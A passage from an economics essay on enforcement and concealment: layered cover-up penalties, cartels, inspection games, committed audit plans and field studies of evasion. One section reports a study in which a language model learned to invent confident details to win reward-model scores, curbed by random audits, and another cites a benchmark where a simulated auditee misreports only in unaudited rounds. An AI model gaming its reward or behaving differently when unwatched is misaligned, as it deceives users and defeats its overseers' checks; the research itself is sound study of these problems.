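Penalties would have to rise with each layer of concealment to discourage every layer. Someone who forges a record to hide a lie avoids the penalty for lying but risks the penalty for forgery, so the penalty for forgery has to be heavier. Courts could hardly apply such a scale, because they would have to tell a cover-up from the cover-up of a cover-up. According to Sanchirico, the US sentencing guidelines suggest lower penalties for the later layers. Judges can also tell a jury to assume that missing documents were damaging. This raises the chance of a penalty for the original offence, but it harms the offender less than that penalty would.

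Penalties for hiding are still useful. In the example with a fine of 40, a penalty harsh enough to stop all hiding would leave the developer facing the full expected fine of 10, which is enough to deter a gain of 5. The penalty could not raise the expected cost of violating above 10, because the developer can always violate without hiding anything.

Sanchirico would keep such penalties but rely more on rules of investigation that make hiding less productive. Investigators can use notes while they question a witness who has none, which makes a detailed false story harder to maintain. Prosecutors can offer deals to employees who bring evidence, which leads some employees to secretly keep copies of documents that the firm destroys. The copies in the thorough audits above also make hiding less productive. They raise the cost of violating from 3.30 to 5.08 and slightly reduce spending on hiding.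 They also make larger fines more effective. At a fine of 400, violating costs 25.4 with the copies and 5.61 without them.

Making hiding harder may lead evaders to spend more on it. If a euro spent on hiding achieved only what half a euro does in the example, violating would cost 5.22, and a developer with a gain of 5 would comply. But a developer with a gain above 5.22 would still violate, and would raise its spending on hiding from 2.30 to 3.22. Sanchirico says that to avoid this, a rule must reduce what an additional euro of hiding achieves.

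Another remedy is a discount for violators who report themselves. Sanchirico discusses a proposal by Robert Innes to set the reduced penalty just below what an unreported violation would cost the violator on average, including the cost of hiding it. In the example, a developer that expects to pay 3.30 would accept a guaranteed fine of 3.20. Deterrence would hardly change, and the developer would have no reason to hide anything.

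Some violators hide better than others, and the agency cannot tell which. A penalty discount large enough to persuade a skilled evader to confess is too generous to a clumsy one. Firms may also confess to small violations to draw attention away from large ones. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for why firms in the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting programme disclosed mostly minor violations.

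### Cartels that respond to fines by charging more

Hiding can also make an offence worse. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that heavier punishment or more enforcement may increase crime when offenders can take steps to avoid punishment. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*, analyse the case of cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Cartel members have met in Switzerland, outside the EU's jurisdiction, and used unregistered phones and encrypted messages.

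Many competition authorities have leniency programmes, under which a firm that reports its cartel pays a reduced fine or none. A cartel therefore survives only if each member expects to do better by staying silent than by informing. If the authority raises the general fine but not the reduced fine, silence becomes less attractive, so the members have to spend more on hiding to keep the cartel together. This lowers the chance of detection, and because the cartel is then less likely to lose any extra profit, its members raise their prices further.

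This perverse effect occurs only under certain conditions. If the fine rises more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel charges less. Without a leniency programme, a higher general fine also reduces the overcharge, because the cartel has to make undercutting less tempting to its members. The perverse effect is also less likely if firms keep their illegal profits after detection, since a larger overcharge then makes informing more tempting.

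Jensen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation and no evidence that overcharges rose after fines did. It implies that how a fine increases with the seriousness of the violation can matter more than its general level. Raising every fine by the same amount gives violators more reason to conceal their violations but no reason to make them less serious.

### Certainty and severity in the evidence

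Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Certainty depends on both how often the agency inspects and how likely an inspection is to find a violation, and these have different effects in the models above. In Heyes's model, frequent inspections have the same strengths and weaknesses as high fines, and only more thorough inspections always help. A higher fine may also lead violators to hide more, which lowers the probability of conviction, so a statistical estimate that holds this probability fixed overstates the fine's actual effect.

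Castriota and Tonin (2019), in *Stay or Flee*, studied a simple form of concealment: drivers fleeing after an accident. In Italian data for 1996 to 2016, drivers were about 20% more likely to flee in darkness, when they are harder for witnesses to identify. Two reforms that raised the penalties for fleeing had no significant effect. The published version (Castriota 2023) used clock changes and the seasons to separate the effect of darkness from other influences. These findings are good evidence that people respond to the chance of being caught. But drivers decide within seconds and may not know the penalty, whereas a company has time to read the law and plan how to evade it.

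Laboratory results conflict on whether harsher penalties deter cheating. In *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, 256 people could earn extra money by cheating on a quiz. Fewer cheated when detection was more certain, but not when the penalty was more severe. In a literature review, Wieclawski (2025) found that most studies of crime data show certainty to be the stronger deterrent, but that the few experiments comparing the two generally find that the size of the fine matters more. Rauhut and Junker's thieves also stole less when the fine was higher.

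Few experiments let people pay to avoid detection. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Potsdam, 228 participants decided whether to take 50 points from someone else. Those who did faced a 25% chance of detection and a fine of 100 points. They could spend up to 20 points on hiding, and each point lowered the chance of detection by one percentage point. About half took the points, and on average they spent about 11 on hiding.

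Each point spent on hiding reduced the expected fine by exactly one point, so a risk-neutral person would have had no reason to prefer hiding. Most of those who took the points still spent points on hiding, which suggests that they disliked risk or the prospect of being caught. Participants rated spending the maximum on hiding as almost as socially inappropriate as taking the points. The fine was the same for everyone, so the experiment does not show whether higher fines lead to more hiding.

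### Frequent and rare penalties for a language model

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared frequent small penalties with rare large ones while training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They used reinforcement learning to train it to write answers that scored well with a reward model, which stands in for human judges. The reward model could not check facts and gave high scores to confident details, so the language model learned to invent them.

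Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the answers. An audited answer received its score from two larger, more reliable reward models, minus a fine if the original score had been much too high. They kept the product of the audit rate and the fine rate at 1 and trained three copies of the model for each combination of rates. Other language models then compared the trained copies' answers with answers from before this training.

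| Audit rate | Fine rate | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The share of wins rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), and rare, heavy fines hardly improved the answers. If only the expected fine mattered, as it does for Becker's risk-neutral offenders, all three audited versions would have done equally well.

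This is partly because training adjusts the model a little after each batch of answers. A rare, very large fine dominates the adjustment for its batch, so the model learns mostly from a few extreme cases.

Audits deter, but each one also replaces a misleading score with a better one. To measure this second effect, Wang and colleagues ran audits without fines at a rate of 5%. The share of wins rose by 1.4 points, about a third of the gain from audits with fines at the same rate, so they concluded that deterrence produced most of that gain. But they did not repeat the test at 20%, where the model receives four times as many corrected scores. If the gain from corrected scores grew in proportion, it would be 5.6 points, more than the whole gain of 4.8 points at that rate. Better information may therefore explain part of the advantage of frequent audits.

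Wang and colleagues make no causal claim about real regulators, and the experiment is weak evidence about how firms respond to fines. The model had no access to the penalty rules and learned about fines only from the ones it received, whereas a firm can respond to a fine that nobody has ever paid. The model also had no budget for hiding from random audits, so the experiment does not test the arguments of Malik or Heyes. The experiment is more relevant to firms that judge the risk of a penalty from their own experience. Where penalties are rare but heavy, such a firm might go for years without a fine and conclude that the risk was low.

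## Committing to an inspection plan

In the simplest inspection game, the agency inspects only if it expects catches to cover the cost, so violations settle at k/r, the rate at which they just do. If the agency instead fixed its audit rate in advance and kept to it whatever developers did, it could eliminate violations with almost the same number of inspections.

### What the agency gains

In the running example, the gain is 10, the fine is 40, an inspection costs 1 and the agency gets a reward of 5 for each catch. Suppose each violation also does harm of 5 that the agency cares about, whether or not it catches the violator. Without commitment, this harm does not change the equilibrium, because an inspection comes too late to prevent it. The table gives average results for 100 developers.

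| | No commitment | Committed to 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 25 | 26 |
| Violations | 20 | 0 |
| Violators caught | 5 | 0 |
| Agency's total payoff | −100 | −26 |

One more inspection removes all 20 violations, because the agency no longer needs a supply of violators to make inspecting worthwhile.

Committing to prevent violations is worthwhile for an agency only if each violation does more than r × g/F of harm, here 1.25. If violations did no harm, the agency's payoff would be 0 without commitment and −26 with it. An agency that puts the harm below 1.25 would rather commit to an inspection rate just under 25% and collect rewards from developers, all of whom would violate.

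### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once everyone complies, the agency is tempted to stop inspecting. Developers can foresee this, so an announcement alone may not deter them.

The agency therefore needs a commitment it cannot easily undo, such as a rate written into law or a budget it may spend only on inspections. Von Stengel describes an inspector who decides whether to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another device with a verifiable probability. He suggests that a treaty could specify the overall frequency of inspections and a public device for drawing them. The device needs to be verifiable because developers can infer little about the rate from a few results. With ten developers, a rate of 26% produces two or three inspections a year on average, but two or three would also be unsurprising at a rate of 20%, which is too low to deter.

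Software can also bind an inspector to a plan. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses networks that pay outside providers to run AI models and can seize the deposit of any provider that cheats. These networks set their enforcement parameters at launch, before providers decide how to behave.

Only the agency can make such an announcement. Maschler (1966) pointed out in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* that the other side has already promised to obey, so it cannot openly threaten to break that promise.

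### A few inspections over many periods

Many agencies have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a limited number of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In this game, the other side violates the agreement at most once and can count the inspections as they happen.

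The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The developer scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none, and the agency's score is the opposite. A developer that doesn't violate in the first period can do so safely in the second if the agency has already used its inspection. If the agency has saved it, the developer complies because it knows the agency will inspect. The table gives the developer's score.

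| | Developer violates in period 1 | Developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency inspects in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
| **Agency saves its inspection** | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the agency inspects in the first period with probability p. The developer then expects (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p from violating at once and p from waiting. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where the developer expects 1/3. Any other probability would give the developer more. If the agency tossed a coin, for example, the developer could wait and expect 1/2. By the same reasoning from the agency's side, the developer violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

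The agency saves its inspection two times out of three because an unused inspection still deters. In von Stengel's general solution, with these scores, n periods and m inspections, the developer expects

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With one inspection in 12 months, this is 11/13, or about 0.85. It falls to 0.55 with three inspections and 0.18 with six.

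The developer gains from seeing the agency's visits. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes site visits, which the other side can observe, from remote surveillance, which it may not notice. If the developer in the two-period game could not see whether the agency had already inspected, the agency could inspect in either period with equal probability. A violation in either period would then give the developer an average payoff of zero, so seeing the visits raises its average payoff by 1/3.

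### Commitment when the agency's visits are limited

The agency gains nothing by committing to an inspection plan in this version of the game, because each side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Maschler changed that assumption. In arms control, a detected violation is bad for the inspector too, since the treaty has failed to prevent it.

Suppose the agency loses 1/2 from a detected violation and 1 from an undetected one, while the developer's scores stay the same. Without commitment, the agency still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, but the developer now violates then with probability 2/3. Catching a violation benefits the agency less than before, so it is willing to inspect only if a violation is more likely. The developer violates at some point with probability 7/9, and the agency loses 2/3 on average.

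If the agency can commit, it announces the same inspection probability of 1/3. The developer then waits and violates only if the agency used its inspection in the first period, which happens a third of the time. The agency's average loss falls to 1/3, while the developer's expected payoff stays at 1/3. The agency no longer needs violations to justify its inspections.

At exactly 1/3, the developer does equally well by violating at once or waiting. According to von Stengel, Maschler assumed that the developer would then choose the option that suited the agency. Maschler also noted that if the developer did not, the agency could get almost the same result by inspecting slightly more often, which would make waiting the better choice for the developer.

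Von Stengel extended the result to a developer that may violate several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages. The developer keeps the gains from earlier thefts, and the game ends when the inspector catches it. The gains may differ, and the last theft may be worth the most if it completes the material for a bomb. The inspector's best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, so he does not need to know what happened in the periods he did not inspect. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it.

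In a game with three months, the agency can inspect once and the developer can violate up to twice, with each violation worth 1. The agency inspects in the first month with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2. If the agency has committed to this plan, the developer complies until the inspection has taken place and then violates in every remaining month. The developer's expected number of violations is 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4.

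A fixed quota of visits is even weaker when the game continues after a violator is caught. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider a firm that can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day. Being caught costs it 1 each time, and legal disposal costs it 1/2 per load. If the firm has 20 loads and 20 days, and the agency has one inspection, the agency should inspect with probability 1/2 each day until it has used the inspection. Until then, dumping costs the firm as much on average as legal disposal, and afterward the firm dumps freely. It expects to pay about 1 in total, compared with 10 for disposing of everything legally.

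### Announcing the odds but not the date

An agency with a fixed audit rate avoids part of this problem. If it selects developers at random each month, a developer that has just been inspected faces the same risk of inspection as before.

Independent random draws can leave some people unchecked for years. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) discusses a US federal agency's recommendation that each employee should have a 10% chance of a repeat background check every year, even after a recent one. After ten years, about 349 out of 1,000 employees would still not have had a repeat check. Guaranteeing one check per decade would prevent this, but an employee who had just been checked would know that they wouldn't be checked again for the next few years. One compromise is to guarantee a check at a random date and add a small chance of another every year.

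Committing to an inspection plan requires the agency to publish the probability of an inspection, but not its date. Publishing the probability deters developers by convincing them that the risk is real, while publishing the date tells them when there is no risk. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a firm that reported honestly in audited rounds and misreported in the others. The firm's advantage disappeared when the auditor published the policy but kept the randomly drawn schedule private. In a field trial among fish vendors, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) found more hiding of illegal fish when monitoring visits followed a predictable schedule.

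The earlier example of concealment shows how valuable surprise can be. The agency inspects 25% of the time, and the fine is 40. If inspections are a surprise, the developer has to pay for hiding before it knows whether anyone will come, and violating costs it 3.30 in hiding and expected fines. If the agency announces its visits, the developer pays for hiding only when a visit is due. It then spends ln 40 = 3.69 on hiding and expects a fine of 1, so each visit costs it 4.69. Since visits come a quarter of the time, violating costs it 1.17 on average.

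The difference also affects Becker's argument for replacing audits with larger fines. If the agency audits a tenth as often and fines ten times as much, violating still costs the developer 3.30 under surprise inspections. Under announced inspections, the cost falls from 1.17 to 0.17, because a developer that knows a visit is coming hides more when the fine is larger. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, similarly find in a more general model that the largest possible fine is always best when inspections are a surprise, but a smaller one may be best when the agency announces them.

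Inspectors can also be more or less visible. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, explains that uniformed staff make passengers think detection is more likely, which deters opportunistic fare evasion, but passengers can also spot and avoid them. Plainclothes staff may catch more evaders but deter fewer. If an agency has promised a certain inspection rate, visible inspections also show that it is keeping its promise. The agency can still make visible inspections unpredictable. The study describes a proposal for station patrols in which the operator picks each day's schedule at random, with a set probability for each schedule.

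### Auditing past violators more often

An agency can also commit to a rule that depends on each developer's record. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a rule in 1988 to explain why many firms comply even though audits are rare and fines are low. Cason and Gangadharan describe the rule and test it in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

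The agency divides firms into two groups. It inspects group 1 rarely and fines violators there lightly, and it inspects group 2 more often and fines violators heavily. When it catches a firm in group 1 violating, it moves the firm to group 2 as well as fining it. When it inspects a firm in group 2 and finds it complying, it returns the firm to group 1 with probability u.

In the experiment, the agency inspected group 1 with probability 20% and fined violators 50, and it inspected group 2 with probability 50% and fined violators 300. Suppose that complying costs a firm 200. The expected fine in group 2 is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But if u is 90%, complying also gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to group 1. Given the experiment's 90% chance of continuing to another period, that chance of returning is worth about 112. This reduces the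 net cost of complying to about 88, which is less than the expected fine, so the firm complies. Cason and Gangadharan call this effect leverage.

The same firm violates whenever it is in group 1, where the expected fine is 10, so firms cheat when they have good records and comply when they have bad ones. In the long run, such firms spend about 69% of their time in group 1, which means they violate most of the time. But the agency inspects them only 29% of the time on average. If it inspected everyone at that rate and charged everyone the higher fine, the expected fine would be 88 and no firm with a compliance cost of 200 would comply.

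The agency could do better by making it harder to leave group 2, up to a point. With u just above 22%, firms would still comply in group 2 and would spend only about 36% of their time in group 1. With u below that, the chance of returning to group 1 would be too small to justify the cost of complying, and firms would violate all the time. The best plan in theory is therefore close to one under which firms never comply. Cason and Gangadharan avoided such settings because earlier experiments had shown that people need more than a marginal incentive to learn the best choice.

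Their 114 participants, students at Purdue University, each made 61 decisions under seven combinations of compliance cost and u. The table gives the share of decisions in group 2 that were violations.

| Cost of complying | Chance of return (u) | Violations predicted | Violations observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
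| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

Leverage worked, but less sharply than the theory predicts. At a cost of 200, a better chance of return should have changed universal violation into universal compliance, but it only reduced violations from 49% to 37%. At a cost of 375, it should have had no effect, but it reduced violations from 81% to 64%. In group 1, participants violated 73% to 93% of the time when the theory predicted they always would. Cason and Gangadharan could explain these results with a quantal response model, but risk aversion did not help explain them.

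The students played against fixed probabilities, so the experiment tests how people respond to the scheme, not whether a real agency would keep to it. On that point, Cason and Gangadharan cite field evidence that US pulp and paper mills caught violating were inspected more often for one or two quarters. They also cite evidence that inspections at Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

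Other rules based on past conduct have different weaknesses. If an agency that catches a taxpayer cheating audits only the next two years, the taxpayer can cheat until caught and then report honestly for two years. Auditing earlier years prevents this, but it requires records that the agency can still check, and nobody can measure last year's emissions now. Adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave, can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

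*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* finds an effect like Harrington's among providers of AI computation. In one of its examples, a provider's deposit is too small for any constant audit rate to deter cheating, but a rule based on the provider's past results deters it.

### Optimal plans against strategic applicants

Two papers from 2026 calculate the best audit policy for an organisation that hands out benefits, loans or places and cannot check every claim. Both assume that the organisation commits to its policy and that applicants know it before they decide whether to lie. They differ in what happens when an applicant would do equally well by lying or telling the truth.

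Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that applicants who would gain equally from lying and honesty choose whichever is worse for the organisation. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie. At an audit rate of p, lying therefore brings 2 − 4p on average, while honesty brings 1, so applicants gain by lying if p is below 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the organisation's payoff is close to 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 25%, all those entitled to 1 may lie, and the payoff drops to 0.25.

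This example has no best audit rate, because for any rate above 25%, a slightly lower rate is cheaper and still deters false claims. This hardly matters in practice, because a rate of 25.1% costs almost nothing extra. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding a policy as close to the best as the organisation likes. That policy may allow some false claims, because when most applicants are entitled to the largest payment, paying it to everyone can be cheaper than auditing enough to stop the rest from claiming it.

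Das and colleagues also show that heavier penalties never harm an organisation that can commit, because it can reduce its audits in proportion and keep applicants' incentives the same. Higher penalties also lead to fewer inspections in Tsebelis's game, but violations continue because the police cannot commit. Das and colleagues do not model hiding or false accusations, either of which could make heavy penalties less attractive.

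They then ask whether the organisation should wait to see how many people make each kind of claim before it sets its audit rates. Waiting gains it nothing, provided that each applicant is too small to affect the totals and penalties rise no more than in proportion to payments. This is consistent with Harrington's result, because his scheme responds to each firm's own record over time rather than to the totals in a single round.

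In the main example of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught lying ends up 2 worse off than one who gets away with it. At an audit rate of 5%, inventing assets has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The choice changes at 20%, where both options cost 0.6. The paper counts this tie as successful deterrence.

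The study concludes that the best audit rate for society is the one that just deters lying, because audits sometimes accuse honest people and more audits would add to these mistakes without preventing more lies. But in the model of Das and colleagues, everything can go wrong at exactly that rate, so the organisation needs to audit slightly more. Applicants also differ in how much they lose when an audit exposes them. If the organisation must use one rate for everyone, the best rate deters those with the most to lose and lets some of the others continue lying, so some remaining fraud does not mean the audit policy has failed.

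## How evaders learn the pattern of inspections

An equilibrium describes the rates of audits and violations that the agency and developers settle into, but not how they reach them. A developer facing a new rule has to guess the audit rate, and it revises the guess depending on whether inspectors visit. The agency learns about violations from the ones it catches. Since each side responds to the other's past behaviour, the audit and violation rates can keep changing for a long time.

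### Why violation and inspection rise and fall

In evolutionary game theory, people imitate others who do better instead of calculating their best choice. In the model of *Inspection and crime prevention*, they don't need to know the audit rate or the fine. A fixed share of people review their conduct in each period, and each reviewer meets someone at random. If that person made the opposite choice and did better, the reviewer may switch, and a larger difference in payoffs makes switching more likely.

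Violators and compliers meet most often when each group makes up half the population, and rarely when one group is tiny. The violation rate v therefore changes in proportion to v(1 − v) and to the average gain from violating:

v′ = v(1 − v)(g − qF).

This is a replicator equation, in which v′ is the rate of change of v over time. If the agency's offices copy one another in the same way, the inspection rate follows

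q′ = q(1 − q)(vr − k).

At the mixed equilibrium, q = g/F and v = k/r, and neither rate changes. If the two rates start from any other mixture of the four choices, they circle the equilibrium and never reach it.

In the running example, 25% of developers are inspected and 20% violate at equilibrium. Suppose that 20% violate but the agency inspects only 10%. Developers then gain on average by violating, so more of them do it. This makes inspecting worthwhile too, and more offices start to inspect. Violation peaks at 77%, when the inspection rate passes 25%, and then falls. Inspections keep increasing until violation is back to 20%, when the agency is inspecting 46% of developers. Offices then give up inspecting as violation continues to fall, reaching 0.2%. Once the inspection rate drops below 25%, violation begins to spread again.

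The cycle repeats exactly, because the quantity

k ln v + (r − k) ln(1 − v) + g ln q + (F − g) ln(1 − q)

stays constant throughout. Over a full cycle, the average rates equal the equilibrium rates, so a higher fine still leaves average violation unchanged. But an evaluation that compared violation at its peak with violation a little later would credit the agency with almost eliminating it.

Small changes to the model make the cycle grow or disappear. If both sides adjust only at intervals, using figures from the previous period, they overshoot and the swings widen. If developers and offices also switch at random, at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time whatever the payoffs, the swings shrink and the rates settle at about 15% violation and 26% inspection. Doubling the fine then reduces violation to about 8%, so the paradox of penalties no longer holds. In Rauhut and Junker's laboratory results,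 theft also fell under the higher fine among people whose choices were partly random.

*Inspection and crime prevention* itself predicts no cycle. In its model, the agency sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the inspection rate with the highest payoff, and each additional inspection costs more than the last. Violation then moves steadily towards a stable level. Either the fast response or the rising costs would be enough to stop the endless cycle. Rising costs also restore some of the fine's effect. If the cost of one more inspection is 4q, the example has the same equilibrium as before, but doubling the fine halves both the inspection rate and the violation rate, because the agency drops its most expensive inspections first.

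If developers learn only by imitating each other and nobody violates, there is no violator to copy, so violation never returns, even if the agency closes. This result is degenerate, because a single developer that tries violating on its own initiative is enough to bring violation back.

When people imitate each other, the violation rate can also depend on past fines. In an extension of the model, people feel less uncomfortable about breaking the law when many others break it, and this discomfort drops sharply at some intermediate violation rate. The same fine can then sustain either a low or a high violation rate. An agency could lower its fine in steps with little effect until, at a critical level, violations jumped. Restoring the old fine would not be enough to bring them back down, because people would by then feel much less uncomfortable about breaking the law. These jumps depend on the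 assumed shape of the discomfort curve, for which the study offers no data.

Large companies plan ahead more than imitators do. In *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015) modelled evaders who know the overall level of violation in the population. Each evader chooses how fast to change its own level of violation, at a cost, to maximise its total payoff. Over a short enough period, this game has a single solution. For longer periods, Kolokoltsov and Yang proved only that a solution exists.

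### A trial with sellers of illegal fish

These models do not establish what evaders actually learn from an inspection. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested this with sellers of illegal fish in Chile. Their paper, *Slippery Fish*, is a later account of the vendor trial mentioned in the discussion of announced inspections. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In September 2015, the national fisheries service sent inspectors to street markets on schedules the researchers had designed. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

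Vendors move between markets in fixed groups called circuits. The researchers assigned 83 of the 106 circuits at random to receive inspections. Inspectors visited some circuits at the same times each week and others on changing days, either once or twice a week. In some towns, the fisheries service also used letters, leaflets and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban.

To measure illegal sales, the researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers, most of them women aged 40 to 50, who looked like typical customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits and asked for hake even when they saw none. They did not know which markets had inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

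Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 18 percentage points compared with the control group, and the consumer campaign reduced it by 13. Combining the two achieved no more than inspections alone. Some vendors kept selling hake but hid it or claimed to have frozen it. When the researchers counted this hake too, the effect of inspections shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant.

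The design of the inspections made a large difference. The table counts hake in any form.

| Measure | Change in share of stalls selling hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | −19 points | $4.51 |
| Predictable visits | −6 points | $13.11 |
| One visit a week | −16 points | $4.13 |
| Two visits a week | −7 points | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | −13 points | $4.98 |

Sales also fell by 36 points in the control group during the month, so the table shows only the additional fall. The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is statistically significant, but the difference between one and two visits a week could be chance (p = 0.28).

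Vendors avoided fines in two main ways. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind their price board. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors rarely fined them. These claims were mostly false. They became more common as time passed after August, stalls without freezers were at least as likely to make them as stalls with freezers, and many vendors told mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh.

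### How more visits can teach evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the weak effect of frequent visits with a model in which vendors learn from each visit. A visit raises a vendor's estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages her from selling. It also shows her where they look and which excuses they accept, which makes selling safer.

Suppose that the vendor estimates the chance of a visit at q̂ and that hiding, at a cost of c, lets her escape the fine in a share s of visits. Selling openly then brings her g − q̂F on average, and selling from hiding brings

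g − q̂F(1 − s) − c.

Suppose a vendor gains 10 from selling, faces a fine of 40 if caught, and can hide her sales at a cost of 1. A vendor who has been inspected only a few times might expect a visit 30% of the time and know how to escape 20% of fines by hiding. On average she would lose 2 by selling openly and 0.6 by hiding, so she stops selling. A vendor who has been inspected more often might expect a visit 50% of the time but know how to escape 70% of fines by hiding. On average she would lose 10 by selling openly but gain 3 by hiding, so she sells and hides it.

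The pattern over the month fits this account. In the first week, frequent and infrequent visits had similar effects. By the last week, vendors visited frequently were selling more hake than those visited infrequently. In inspected markets, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake were hiding or freezing it by then. After a fourth visit, almost every vendor who still sold hake hid or froze it. No vendor did this in control markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected circuit.

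This is better evidence that vendors learned to hide than that extra visits caused more selling. The researchers had not registered their tests of the learning model in advance, and the difference between one and two visits is imprecisely estimated. The model also predicts that the disadvantage of frequent visits is temporary. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulation, frequent visits deter more than infrequent ones at first, less between about periods 12 and 24, and more again once vendors in both groups have learned all they can. The trial lasted a month, but an agency that inspects for years has less reason to limit visits and more reason to change what its inspectors look at.

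The consumer campaign reduced what vendors could earn from hake rather than raising their risk, so it gave them no pattern to learn. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or freeze fish. Chile has since expanded the campaign and made its fish inspections less predictable, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, an account by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial.

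### Moving to where inspectors are absent

Predictable visits failed in Chile partly because vendors shifted their sales to avoid them. A given vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays without inspections, and sometimes closed her stall where she expected an inspection. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial because the fisheries service chose which of a circuit's markets to visit.

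Whether an agency should spread its visits evenly or concentrate them depends on how many it can make. Suppose vendors work in two markets and sell unless the chance of a visit exceeds 25%. If the agency has a total visit probability of 60% to divide between the markets, an equal split gives 30% in each and deters sales in both. If it has only 30%, an equal split gives 15% in each and deters nobody, whereas concentrating on one market deters sales there. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove a general version of this result for vendors who have finished learning.

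Poachers may also move away from patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (*Game Theory on the Ground*, 2020) studied ranger patrols in two Ugandan national parks from 2010 to 2016. They divided the parks into one-kilometre squares and estimated how the chance of finding snares or other signs of poaching depended on past patrols. They allowed for how attractive each square was to poachers and for how hard rangers were searching at the time, because rangers who walk further find more snares.

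In every version of the analysis, more patrolling in the past was associated with less poaching. In the year-by-year estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous year's patrolling lowered the odds of finding poaching by about 26%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the previous year's finds of poaching lowered the odds by about 40%. Xu and colleagues suggest that poachers notice a missing snare more readily than they notice a patrol. In one park, only 111 of 89,491 patrol observations were of poachers themselves.

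More finds in the eight surrounding squares had the opposite effect, raising the odds of later poaching in the middle square by about half. Xu and colleagues conclude that poachers had moved.

That conclusion is plausible, but the estimate doesn't fully support it. The neighbour variable measures past finds, not patrols. If a gang starts working in an area, or a herd moves into it, rangers will find snares in several adjoining squares one after another, even if no patrol has displaced anyone. The deterrent effect of past finds may also be overestimated, because a square with unusually many snares one year tends to return to its average the next. Xu and colleagues leave open how much patrols reduced poaching across a whole park. That matters most to the agency, because patrols that only move poachers around protect particular places but not the park's animals overall.

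Evaders can also shift their activity to times when no one is monitoring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air-monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on those days with pollution on the other five. Because almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle, any regular difference is likely to be a response to the monitoring.

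Around sites that measured pollution one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the county's air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when one of the one-in-six-day monitors closed.

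Evidence from closed monitors suggests that polluters cut pollution briefly on monitored days and otherwise carried on as usual, rather than moving production to unmonitored days. These cuts reduced the total harm slightly, whereas moving production would have left it the same. But they also made the official readings too low, so a county could appear to meet an air quality standard when it did not.

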